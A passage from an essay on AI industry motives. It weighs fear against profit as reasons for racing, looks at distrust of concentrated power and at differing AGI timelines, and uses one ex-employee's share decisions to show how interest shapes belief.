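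Developers who race out of fear should welcome a limit that binds everyone, whereas those who race for profit should resist one that lowers everyone's profits. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all asked for common limits, which supports the fear explanation. Anthropic's draft bill is evidence against that explanation, because the company asked Congress for much less than Amodei asks for in his essays.

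Distrust of other people's power has also shaped the industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders with such a powerful technology, former employees told Nolan, though personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman also played a part. Zuckerberg fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI.

This fear is more convincing in people who also limit their own power. Zuckerberg has not offered to give up his voting control of Meta. Anthropic's independent trust is a real concession, but the company's founders are set to keep a narrow majority of the shareholder votes.

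Beliefs about AGI may explain more of the disagreement than either fear. Someone who expects AI to outthink every human by 2028 has good reason to deny China chips now and accept strict rules, while a person who thinks it will need human supervision for decades can reasonably favor selling chips and letting companies compete. Albergotti sees the quarrel between Sacks and Clark this way and, after long experience of "corporate BS", believes Clark and Amodei are sincerely worried.

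Such beliefs partly depend on interest, because people find it easier to believe what pays them. They also choose employers who share their views, so a company full of sincere people can still have a policy that follows its revenue. Coxon's case is a clearer test than any company's. He lost money by leaving Anthropic before all his shares had vested. But he kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money", and promised to donate their value to AI safety groups only after people ridiculed him for wanting to keep the money.
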